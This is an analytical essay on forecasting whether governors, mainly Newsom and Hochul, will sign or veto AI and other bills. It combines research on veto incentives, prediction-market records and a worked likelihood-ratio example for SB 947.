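Klarner and Karch (2008), in *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?*, compared two explanations for vetoes in 48 states from 1971 to 2002: the governor's personality and background, and circumstances that would push any governor the same way. Circumstances explained much more. The governor's formal powers, the party makeup of the legislature and the electoral cycle all contributed, while the only personal trait with a clear effect was earlier service as a state legislator, which was associated with slightly fewer vetoes. A forecaster facing a new governor such as Xavier Becerra should therefore look at the legislature and the calendar before reading profiles of him. But the study explains how much governors use the veto and doesn't explain why they veto one bill rather than another.

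Governors generally veto more when the other party controls the legislature. In MultiState's 2026 figures, however, one party controlled both chambers and the governor's office in six of the ten states with the highest veto rates. MultiState calls this counterintuitive, but about three-quarters of all states have one-party control, so they are underrepresented in the top ten. Still, two of the six, Colorado and California, had the highest veto rates of all, so one-party control doesn't mean that a governor will sign whatever the legislature passes.

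Death penalty bills show how much a bill's subject matters. In states that had the penalty in 1999, governors vetoed 7.8 percent of the bills restricting it that reached them over the next two decades, and 5.2 percent of the bills supporting it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to veto restrictions. With other factors held constant, governors were also more likely to veto when the other party controlled the whole legislature, and in their last year before reaching a term limit.

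Governors' stated beliefs were a mixed guide to how they handled death penalty bills. Only three governors vetoed any bill that supported the death penalty, and Tim Kaine of Virginia, a long-time opponent of executions, stood out among them. Jerry Brown of California and Terry McAuliffe of Virginia had also spoken against the death penalty, but they let most such bills become law. New Hampshire's Chris Sununu vetoed repeal two years in a row, and in 2019 legislators narrowly overrode him.

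The last-year effect doesn't fit Newsom, whose overall veto rate fell in 2026. Death penalty bills may be a special case, since they are controversial enough for a governor to put off until they have no more elections to face.

Override rules affect what legislators send as well as what governors veto. McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan (2018), in *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success*, used state budgets for 1987 to 2011, because a governor proposes a figure and the legislature then enacts one. For each state and year they calculated

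gap = |proposed budget ÷ population − enacted budget ÷ population|

A smaller gap means the governor came closer to getting what he asked for. The gap was $20 to $33 per resident smaller, in 2000 dollars, in states where an override takes more than a simple majority. McGrath and colleagues estimate that a higher threshold would be worth $96 million to $158 million to the governor of Alabama, which requires only a simple majority. The uncertainty is wide, with the 95 percent intervals of the three main estimates together running from $1 to $58 per resident. The evidence that a two-thirds rule helps governors more than a three-fifths rule is even weaker, partly because only seven states use three-fifths.

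This study measures influence over budgets rather than vetoes. Its logic is that legislators who can't override a veto adjust the bill before they pass it. *Gubernatorial Veto Powers and the Size of Legislative Coalitions* likewise finds that the strength of the veto changes how legislatures make law. A strong veto might therefore lead to more vetoes, because legislators can't easily override them, or fewer, because legislators have already changed their bills. Klarner and Karch found more vetoes where overrides were harder, but governors with stronger veto powers vetoed fewer death penalty bills.

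In Indiana, where a simple majority can override a veto, the last Democratic administration issued 58 vetoes between 1997 and 2005, while recent governors have issued a handful. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana has always had a weak veto power* suggests that governors may now see vetoes as futile. But the recent governors are Republicans working with large Republican majorities, so they may have less to object to. Overriding was also harder in practice than the simple-majority rule implies, since legislators overrode only 26.8 percent of the Democrats' vetoes even though Republicans controlled at least one chamber throughout.

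### What a veto costs with voters

If vetoing popular bills hurts presidents politically, polls should help predict vetoes. In *By All Means*, Reeves, Rogowski and colleagues (2016) asked 1,034 Americans whether a president who opposed a bill on the environment, trade, or travel from countries with epidemics should veto it. They randomly varied the share of the public that supposedly backed each bill. When told that 20 percent backed it, about two-thirds of respondents approved of a veto. At 80 percent, only about a quarter did. Raising public support from 48 to 52 percent cut approval of a veto by 11 to 18 points, so people seem to care a good deal about whether a majority is on the president's side.

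The respondents were online volunteers judging imaginary bills. As a check, Reeves and colleagues found polls on six real bills from 1995 to 2015 and compared support for the bill with support for a veto. The correlation was −0.82, close to the −1 of a perfect trade-off. Without the 1995 budget it would weaken to about −0.49, and five bills are too few to establish much.

A veto can lose an executive public support without that loss determining whether he vetoes. In the 36 poll questions that Rice and Kernell collected, support for carrying out a threatened veto ranged from 10 to 69 percent. Of the 20 bills whose outcomes they traced, presidents vetoed ten, seven died in Congress and three became law. Average support for a veto did not differ significantly among the three groups. A sample of 20 bills could be too small to detect a moderate effect, but anyone using these polls to predict vetoes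 would have done poorly.

Rice and Kernell estimate that a Democrat who approves of a Democratic president has a 72 percent chance of supporting the president's veto, but only a 20 percent chance if the survey question says that Democrats wrote the bill. The 20 percent figure comes from a single survey. If it is even roughly right, Newsom and Hochul, who mostly veto bills from their own party, lose more support from a prominent veto than a president facing the other party does. That is a mild reason to expect them to sign a prominent bill.

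The cost also depends on the explanation people hear. According to *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, people who learned that Congress had provoked a veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure. A governor can hope to shift blame to the legislature in a similar way by persuading voters that the bill was badly written, so sincere and insincere governors both have a reason to write a persuasive message. *Public attitudes toward presidential veto powers* (2018) reports that support for using the veto depends on people's party and their opinions of the president and Congress, so the same message will persuade some voters and not others.

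### Why a motive found afterwards proves little

Suppose that each of the nine pressures in the table is equally likely to favor a signature or a veto, and that none has any influence on the governor. The chance that at least one of them favors whatever he did is

1 − (1/2)⁹ ≈ 99.8%

Even with only three independent pressures, each equally likely to favor or oppose a decision, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one favors it. Someone who looks for a motive after the decision will nearly always find a group that gained from it. Finding one is almost worthless as evidence, because it would probably happen whether or not the group had any influence.

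In September 2026, for example, Newsom signed most of the unions' AI bills, which looks like courting labor before a presidential campaign. But in the same month he vetoed Assembly Bill 1383, which public employee unions had sponsored and the Legislature had passed almost unanimously. It would have raised pensions and let public safety workers retire at 55 instead of 57. Newsom objected to the cost and recalled the pension fights before the state cut benefits in 2012, "an era of California history I do not wish to repeat". *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* (Walters, 2026) compares this and two other vetoes to Jerry Brown's theory that a politician steers like a canoeist, paddling on the left and then on the right.

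Walters may well have read him correctly. But a theory that covers both a favor to the unions and a rebuff to them can't fail unless its author says beforehand which side comes next. The remedy is to write down each pressure and the direction it should push before the governor acts, and to leave a blank where the direction is unclear. For AB 1383, the sheet might have looked like this:

| Pressure | Evidence | Prediction |
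|---|---|---|
| Organized support | Public employee unions sponsored the bill | Signature |
| Party and vote | His own party, almost unanimous | Signature |
| Ambition, with union members as the audience | He was preparing to run for president | Signature |
| Budget | Higher pension costs for state and local governments | Veto |
| Override threshold | Enough votes, but no override since 1979 | Blank |

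Three of the four predictions would have been wrong. This sheet was written after the event, so it only illustrates the method. A real one needs a date and has to stay in the record even if its predictions are wrong.

The record must also include bills on which the pressure was against signing. For the unions' nine AI bills and AB 1383, a rule that Newsom signs what unions back would have been right seven times out of ten. A rule that he signs everything would have done equally well, so only bills that unions opposed could show whether their support made any difference.

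Plausible predictions about incentives fail often enough to be worth testing. Earlier research suggested eight predictions about which governors would veto death penalty bills, apart from the effect of party. Three held up: governors vetoed less the longer they had served and where legislatures were more professional, and women vetoed somewhat more, though only 12 of the governors were women. Four were the opposite of what happened, including the idea that former legislators and lawyers would veto less to avoid conflict. Experience in Congress had no clear effect. Someone could have explained any of these results convincingly after the fact.

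Gerez and Miller set a good example by registering their statistical models before testing whether elections affect governors' willingness to commute death sentences. Neither the timing of elections nor term limits made much difference, but governors did commute more sentences between a successor's election and inauguration. This result is easier to believe because the registered tests could have contradicted the theory that elections matter, and partly did. Gilmour's study of vetoes has a similar strength because it relied on what reporters wrote before the president acted.

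### A few bills, or the ones that matter?

When CalMatters asked about the role of politics in the 2024 vetoes, a Newsom spokesperson said the veto messages speak for themselves. Micheli similarly estimated that politics decides only a small number of bills. He said governors and their staff look at the policy first and then at the cost.

In *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog argues that Newsom defers to technology companies. Newsom had just advertised 17 AI bills he had signed, but Kloczko points to five he vetoed: SB 1047, the driverless truck bill AB 2286, and bills on children's data, crash reports from driverless vehicles, and a browser setting that would tell every website not to sell a user's data. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, had opposed all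 five, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed all but the one on crash reports.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The five bills are 0.4 percent of the 1,206 that reached Newsom that year, so politics could have decided all five and Micheli would still be right about the bills as a whole. But those five matter more than most of the others for forecasting AI regulation.

Starting from the vetoes weakens Kloczko's case. TechNet opposed all the ones he chose, but he doesn't give its position on the 17 bills that Newsom signed. If TechNet had opposed 2 of those, its opposition would have been 8.5 times as common among the vetoed bills as among the signed ones, which would be strong evidence. If it had opposed 12, the ratio would have been only 1.4. Even the higher ratio would not establish the motive, since a real defect in a bill can concern both an industry and a governor.

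His best example is the browser bill, AB 3048, because one of its sponsors was the state's own privacy agency. Newsom wrote that most browsers already had the setting or allowed users to add it. According to Consumer Watchdog, Chrome, Safari and Edge, with nearly 90 percent of the market, had no such setting, and Safari would not accept the add-on. A doubtful claim like this in a veto message is a warning sign. Yet in October 2025 Newsom signed AB 566, which requires the setting in browsers but leaves out phone operating systems, which his veto message had singled out. This supports his stated reason, though less strongly than it first appears, because the change also spared Apple and Google, which make the leading phone systems as well as browsers.

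The most useful evidence comes from decisions on which the two accounts predict different things:

| Situation | If the reason is real | If he defers to industry | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version fixes the defect, but industry still objects | Signature | Veto on a new ground | He signed SB 947 over the Chamber's opposition |
| The defect remains, but the bill no longer costs industry much | Veto | Signature | He signed SB 53 with its size threshold intact |
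| An industry wants a bill that has a flaw he usually objects to | Veto | Signature | He vetoed a tax exemption for hydrogen fuel on cost |

The first and third cases support the stated reason, and the second supports Consumer Watchdog's explanation. The third is the weakest evidence because hydrogen producers are not technology companies, and a governor might resist one industry while deferring to another. The same weakness applies to the governor's 2024 veto, on safety grounds, of a bill that would have benefited hospitals by letting them seek five more years to make their buildings safe in earthquakes.

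Newsom's veto of AB 1383 adds a case in which his allies lost. Cost is a hard reason to test because a deficit is itself one of the nine pressures, so a governor who cites it may be describing the pressure accurately. But a forecaster can check whether he applies the objection to his allies. Newsom had cited cost against all kinds of bills for years, and he did so again when unions he needed were asking for the money. A forecaster could have predicted the veto from that record, but not from a count of endorsements.

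## Combining reasons and incentives into a probability

Before the pension veto, a forecaster could have known both Newsom's record on cost and the list of unions behind the bill, and the two pointed in opposite directions. Working in a fixed order makes it easier to weigh such evidence without letting a hunch about the outcome color each step:

1. Write a question whose outcome anyone can check, with a deadline.
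2. Choose a base rate before reading the news about this particular bill.
3. Classify the reason the executive gave for the veto.
4. Compare the new bill with each objection, one at a time.
5. List the incentives that have changed since the veto and the way each one pushes.
6. Convert the base rate to odds, then multiply by one likelihood ratio for the objections and another for the incentives.
7. Record the forecast with its date and reasons, and score it once the executive acts.

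Forecasting platforms offer good models for the first step, defining the event. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a federal AI law would be enacted before January 2026. It counted only a statute that explicitly mentioned AI and created binding requirements, excluding executive orders, research funding and general technology laws. The crowd's final forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed.

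A forecasting question also has to specify which event resolves it. *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education* (2025), from the forecasting company Good Judgment, was set to resolve on Hochul's signature or veto of the RAISE Act, regardless of any later override. *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, on the betting site Polymarket, stayed open after a veto in case the Legislature overrode it. Either rule works, but they define different forecasts. As with SB 1220, a question about a successor bill also has to define "successor" and be void if no such bill reaches the governor.

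The fourth step is easy to do carelessly. In 2025, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry revived the twice-vetoed ban on driverless trucks but limited it to deliveries made directly to homes and businesses, according to CalMatters. The earlier bills had covered all driverless trucks over 10,001 pounds. She hoped the changes would appeal to Newsom, but his main objection had been that the motor vehicle department already had authority over the trucks. A narrower ban does not address that objection, so the forecaster should mark it as unmet, even if the concession looks large.

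### A worked forecast: SB 947

Marr (2026) reported in *Punching In* that by June 2026 California's Senate had passed SB 947, a revived version of the vetoed "No Robo Bosses Act". Suppose a forecaster had asked, a week before the September 30 deadline, whether Newsom would sign it. He signed it, so the example can only illustrate the arithmetic, not test the method.

Newsom signs about 87 percent of all bills, but the returning bills that reached him in 2025 are a closer comparison for SB 947. By the earlier rough estimate, he signed between 40 and 84 percent of those. Because SB 947 dealt with a contested subject, the example starts near the lower end, at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. This figure fits the data, but no better than 60 percent would.

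The shares used below to calculate the ratio for the objections are judgments, because nobody has counted how often successor bills met the objections in a governor's veto message.

| How the new bill treats the stated objections | Share of successors the governor signs | Share the governor vetoes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets most or all of them | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Meets some | 45% | 45% | 1 |
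| Meets none | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

Data on presidents' veto threats can inform these judgments. Cameron and colleagues studied a sample of threatened bills that, weighted to represent all bills, amounts to about 256 signatures and 69 vetoes. Congress had met some but not all of the president's objections in 67 percent of the signed bills and 52 percent of the vetoed ones, a signed-to-vetoed ratio of 1.3. It had met all of them in 33 percent of the signed bills and none of the vetoed ones. Even if the true share among vetoes were as high as 4 percent, the ratio would be about 8. Congress had conceded nothing in 48 percent of the vetoed bills and in none of the signed ones in the sample, so that ratio is close to zero.

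The table uses less extreme numbers at both ends because a veto message is more likely than a veto threat to leave out objections, and because presidents made most of those threats when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress.

SB 947 kept the human check on firing and narrowed the rest, which addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 7 was "overly broad". It did not address his wish to see first how the privacy agency's rules worked. A strict coder would record that the bill met only some of his objections and use a ratio of 1. The example uses 3, on the assumption that breadth was the more serious objection.

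The incentives had changed too. Unions had told Newsom in February that AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run. In September he visited South Carolina, which according to Johnson votes first in the 2028 Democratic primary. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, but opposition from business groups was not new. The example uses a ratio of 2, which is not based on data. Using the fact that Newsom signed seven of the unions' nine bills would be cheating, because he had not yet acted on most of them.

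The calculation is then

1 × 3 × 2 = 6, and 6 ÷ (6 + 1) ≈ 86%

If SB 947 had met none of the objections, the same incentives would have given

1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33%

The table shows how far both answers move under other plausible numbers.

| Assumptions | Objections met | None met |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 86% | 33% |
| Incentives have not changed (ratio of 1) | 75% | 20% |
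| Stated reasons matter less (1.5 and 0.5) | 75% | 50% |
| Stated reasons matter more (6 and 0.1) | 92% | 17% |
| Start from 40% | 80% | 25% |
| Start from 84% | 97% | 72% |

If the bill meets the objections, the estimated chance of a signature is at least 75 percent in every version, so forecasters don't need to settle the exact ratios. If it meets none of them, the estimates range from 17 to 72 percent, and the choice of base rate widens that range the most. A better base rate is therefore most useful when a sponsor reintroduces an unchanged bill.

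Under the strict coding, with a ratio of 1 for the objections, SB 947 had a 67 percent chance of being signed. Newsom signed it, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.11 and the 86 percent forecast gets 0.02. A forecaster who ignored the details and used Newsom's 87 percent signing rate would have scored 0.017, slightly better than either. One forecast can't show which approach is best. Among 20 forecasts of 86 percent, about 17 should come true. If 13 or fewer did, the forecaster would have good reason to suspect overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 2 percent of the time. Few people will forecast 20 successors to AI bills, so it makes sense to practice on the 80 or more vetoed bills that return to the California Legislature in a year.

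### When the reason and the incentive are the same evidence

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if meeting the objections makes a change in incentives no more likely, both among bills the governor would sign and among bills the governor would veto. This condition often fails. Suppose an industry complains that a bill is too broad, the governor vetoes it as too broad, and the sponsor narrows it. The narrowing answers the veto message and also ends the industry's opposition, so a forecaster who multiplies the ratios counts the same change twice.

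Invented counts for 100 successor bills that a governor would sign and 100 that the governor would veto illustrate the size of the error.

| Evidence | Among 100 signed | Among 100 vetoed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections met | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Industry drops its opposition | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Both, if they are unrelated | 27 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Both, if narrowing a bill usually brings about both | 40 | 12 | 3.3 |

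In the last row, the industry drops its opposition to 40 of the 45 narrowed bills that the governor signs and to 12 of the 15 that the governor vetoes. Once a forecaster knows that the sponsor has narrowed the bill, learning that the industry has dropped its opposition multiplies the odds of a signature by only (40/45) ÷ (12/15) ≈ 1.1, not 2. Starting from even odds, the correct forecast after both events is a 77 percent chance that the governor signs, not 86.

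To correct for this, the forecaster should start with the stronger piece of evidence, then estimate how much more common the other is before signatures than before vetoes in cases where the first is present. If that is too hard to judge, treating the two as one piece of evidence is safer. Here, doing so gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The right answer lies between 75 and 86 percent, and is closer to 75 the more the two overlap.

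*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that technology groups lobbied aggressively on two California chatbot bills in 2025, and that Newsom vetoed the sweeping one and signed the narrower one. His objection to the first bill's breadth overlapped almost entirely with the industry's dislike of it, so the two should share one ratio. The overlap was smaller for SB 947 because the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the narrowed bill and the unions applied separate pressure. A cautious forecaster might still cut the second ratio from 2 to 1.7, since the unions' campaign may have encouraged the sponsor and the governor's staff to agree on a text. That would lower the forecast only from 86 to 84 percent.

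### When a stated reason deserves more or less weight

The ratios of 3 and 0.25 suit an ordinary veto message. Ratios of 5 and 0.1 are defensible for a reason that seems unusually reliable, and 1.5 and 0.6 for a weak one, though these numbers are also judgments.

A specific reason deserves more weight because a sponsor can address it and others can check whether the sponsor did. When Newsom vetoed the browser privacy bill in 2024, he specifically objected to its coverage of phone operating systems. The next year's bill left them out, and he signed it.

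So does a conditional reason, in which the executive says what would have to happen first. Sponsors could tell from Glenn Youngkin's request for a study of Virginia's state contracts that he would veto a bill that ignored its recommendations.

Repetition also helps, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much. If an executive has done the same thing in all *n* earlier cases, and nothing else is known, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of the same again as

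(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

By 2025, Newsom had vetoed similar diversity audit bills six times in a row, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 7/8 chance, or about 88 percent, of a seventh veto. For the driverless truck ban, which he had vetoed twice, it gives 75 percent. The rule assumes that the bill and the governor stay much the same.

A reason is most reliable when the executive would lose something by abandoning it. If Hochul had turned against the amendments she negotiated to the RAISE Act, sponsors would have had little incentive to accept her terms on other bills.

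Vague reasons deserve less weight. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the children's chatbot bill, its backers did not know what to change. Danny Weiss of Common Sense, a children's advocacy group, said they needed "a better understanding of what the governor's concerns are" (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). The bill's author thought it already allowed educational and other safe uses. The laws Newsom signed in 2026 included limits on chatbot sessions (LAist, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026), which nobody could have predicted from the veto message.

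"Premature" is a weak reason unless the executive names an event that will end the wait. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he wrote that "we should assess the efficacy of these regulations" before passing new laws (*Gov. Newsom Vetoes Major California Workplace AI Law*). An assessment has no obvious end, and he signed SB 7's successor before businesses had to comply with the main rules. Waiting for the guidelines he cited against the call center bill was a better condition, because anyone could see when they came out.

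An official's stated reasons lose nearly all their predictive value once a successor takes office. When Xavier Becerra takes over from Newsom, the forecaster will need a new base rate. The likelihood ratio for an objection in Newsom's veto messages should also fall to about 1, unless Becerra has endorsed the objection or it came from an agency whose staff stay on.

A shock can also make past objections less predictive, even when the governor stays the same. After AI agents attacked companies in 2026, Newsom asked his agencies to study a kill switch like the one in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. After such an event, the forecaster should move both objection ratios toward 1 and focus mainly on the incentives.

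These rules can produce a forecast for a case that is still undecided. Suppose New York's legislators send Hochul a successor to the AI warning bill in 2027. Her complaint about breadth was specific, but her mention of "pragmatic challenges" was not, so a ratio of 2 seems fair if the new bill exempts art and fiction, and 0.4 if it doesn't. The trade groups show no sign of changing their position, so the incentive ratio is 1. Starting from 50 percent, the chance that she signs is 67 percent with the exemptions and 29 percent without them. The forecast is void if no successor reaches her by the end of 2027. If her office agreed on a text with the sponsors beforehand, a forecast above 90 percent would be reasonable, and her 2026 message would hardly matter.

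### How forecasters have done on AI bills

Before Newsom decided on SB 1047, there was no veto message to interpret, so people argued from base rates and incentives. In the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant started from a veto rate of 15 percent and asked why anyone would go much higher. Others answered that the bill was unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, had publicly opposed it, and one participant believed she had never done so with a California Democrat's state bill. Seven Democratic legislators had voted no and others had not voted. Newsom also wanted to be president, so he had more reason than the legislators to care about Pelosi's opinion and about large technology companies. One participant put the chance of a veto at 60 percent and another at 80 percent.

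Traders on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money on events, agreed with the higher figure. Nine days before the decision, prices in its market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* implied a 77 percent chance of a veto, 17 percent of a signature and 6 percent that the bill would become law unsigned. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the traders' 23 percent forecast of enactment had a Brier score of 0.05. A forecast based on the 15 percent veto rate would have scored 0.72.

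Traders did less well at interpreting Newsom's reasons afterwards. In the comments on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, several doubted that he meant what he had written. One predicted that next time "the people with real power will get the veto they wanted", but Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. The law firm Linklaters, in *A delicate balance*, took his message and his new expert group at face value and correctly wrote that California's efforts to regulate AI were far from over. The trader who predicted another veto was still partly right, because the industry had escaped the requirements it disliked most.

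The table shows the forecasts that a bill would become law, on the dates for which copies of the prices survive.

| Bill | Date of forecast | Chance of becoming law | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | September 20, 2024 | 23% | Vetoed | 0.05 |
| Any California AI safety bill in 2025 | September 13, 2025 | 52% | Signed | 0.23 |
| RAISE Act | October 13, 2025 | 62% | Signed | 0.14 |
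| RAISE Act | December 6, 2025 | 70% | Signed | 0.09 |
| RAISE Act | December 8, 2025 | 80% | Signed | 0.04 |
| RAISE Act | December 16, 2025 | 43% | Signed | 0.32 |

The second row comes from Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, where only about a dozen people had traded by the day the legislative session ended. The RAISE figures come from Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, except for the 80 percent figure. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* (2025) quotes that figure from a Manifold market.

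Traders cut their estimate for the RAISE Act almost in half in the eleven days before Hochul signed it. On December 11, the market's operator announced that a near copy of SB 53 would not count as the RAISE Act, so some traders may have been betting on whether the final text would count rather than on whether Hochul would sign. But the price was also down, at 49 percent, on December 16 in Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, which depended only on whether she signed the act. Trump's order against state AI laws, also signed on December 11, may have frightened traders. If so, they overrated an incentive that had little visible effect on Hochul's decision. Good Judgment's crowd forecast was no steadier, at one point rising 28 points in a day to 59 percent.

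After the signing, it was still unclear whether the amended act counted as the same bill. Once the final text became public in January, the person running the market asked two AI models. Both answered yes, and traders who had bet on enactment won. He had sold his own position before asking so that he would have no stake in the answer. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by listing in advance the provisions that a successor bill must keep.

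The last available market prices for the three decisions have an average Brier score of 0.20. Always predicting 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and always giving an 85 percent chance of a signature would have scored 0.26. The traders' advantage comes entirely from SB 1047. Their average would have been 0.11 if the last available RAISE price were the one from December 8. Three decisions are too few to judge how well such markets predict governors' decisions.

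### Models that predict bills

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) compares how well a bill's text and its context, such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party, predicted whether bills in Congress became law from 2001 to 2015. Context predicts better for newly introduced bills, text predicts better with the latest version and information, and the two together always predict best. This supports comparing the objections in a veto message with the final text of a successor bill rather than with the version its sponsor announced.

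*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) extended the approach to all 50 states, using more than a million bills. Its models were on average 18 percent more accurate than a separate baseline for each state. They predicted whether a bill would get a floor vote but did not predict what the governor would do.

A newer project, 535.fyi's *Track record* (2026), splits the problem for Congress into stages:

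P(law) = P(floor vote) × P(passes if voted on) × P(survives the other chamber and the president)

In tests on past Congresses, the combined forecast had about a tenth less error than the base rate (a skill score of 0.09 to 0.13). As of June 2026, none of its live forecasts had reached an outcome. The model includes the president only as part of its last stage, so it gives little information about vetoes.

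*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the fate of 99 AI bills, 38 of which had become law. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on bills that passed and bills that failed. A rule that looked only at whether a bill was a U.S. federal one scored 0.86, because Congress enacts so few. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80. Adding a dated list of earlier events raised the score to 0.89, and all of the gain came from the minority of bills with any recorded events. A version with several AI agents scored 0.96, but it used models trained after most of the bills had been decided, so the outcomes may have been in their training data. For forecasting these bills, jurisdiction and earlier events were more useful than a close reading of the text.

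General tests of AI forecasters are more encouraging. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, without access to the news. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while always giving the average rate would have scored about 0.216. These are older models, and systems that search for information do much better. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, by July 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The comparison also covers questions of all kinds, including economic statistics, so it does not show how well these systems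 predict what a governor will do.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the benchmark's market questions, for which forecasters receive the current market price. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, none reliably beat that price after adjusting for the number of comparisons. So if a bill has a busy market, its price is probably a better starting point than any base rate. But the traders have already read the veto message and the lobbying news, so multiplying the price by ratios for the same evidence would count it twice. The ratios are useful for new information and for the many bills on which nobody is betting.

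### Errors that spoil a forecast or its score

Hindsight is the hardest error to avoid when reconstructing old cases. Anyone who knows that Newsom signed SB 947 will be inclined to say that the bill met his objections, and this may have influenced the ratio of 3 in the worked example. Careful researchers make this error too, as Le and colleagues found when they checked the "prior" events in their data and saw that 229 of them cited analyses published after the date of the bill. The remedy is to use only documents dated before the decision, and to have someone who doesn't know the outcome choose the ratios.

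Another common mistake is to forget the bills that never reach the governor. Assemblymember James Gallagher reintroduced a vetoed bill to let families visit patients during pandemics, and his new version did not get a hearing. Someone who had given it an 86 percent chance of becoming law, because it answered the veto message, would have had a Brier score of 0.74 without learning anything about Newsom. If a successor has a 60 percent chance of reaching the desk and an 86 percent chance of a signature once there, the chance that it becomes law is

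0.60 × 0.86 ≈ 52%

The missing bills also distort the ratios. Legislative leaders often know what the governor dislikes and hold back bills that don't address the objection, so many bills that would have drawn a second veto die in committee. A forecaster who estimates the ratios from vetoes and signatures alone will therefore set the ratio for unmet objections too high and underestimate how much an unmet objection lowers a bill's chances of becoming law.

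Forecasting a signature when the real question is enforcement causes the largest errors for anyone who has to plan around a law. Polis signed Colorado's first AI law in 2024, and legislators replaced it before any company had to comply. On the RAISE Act, Manifold's rules made clear that the act would count as law even if federal preemption stopped it from taking effect. Good Judgment asked separately whether a court would block any part of the act by November 14, 2026. A company that wants to know whether it will face a penalty needs to multiply through all the stages. With an 86 percent chance of a signature, an 80 percent chance that the law takes effect on time and a 50 percent chance that the attorney general brings a case within a year, the answer is

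0.86 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 34%

The last two figures are only illustrations, and a governor's veto message is little help in estimating either, because they depend on judges, the attorney general and legislators who may amend the law before it takes effect. Forecasting those stages requires evidence about these decision-makers and separate base rates, such as GAO's finding that agencies had not carried out roughly one-third of contested federal provisions.
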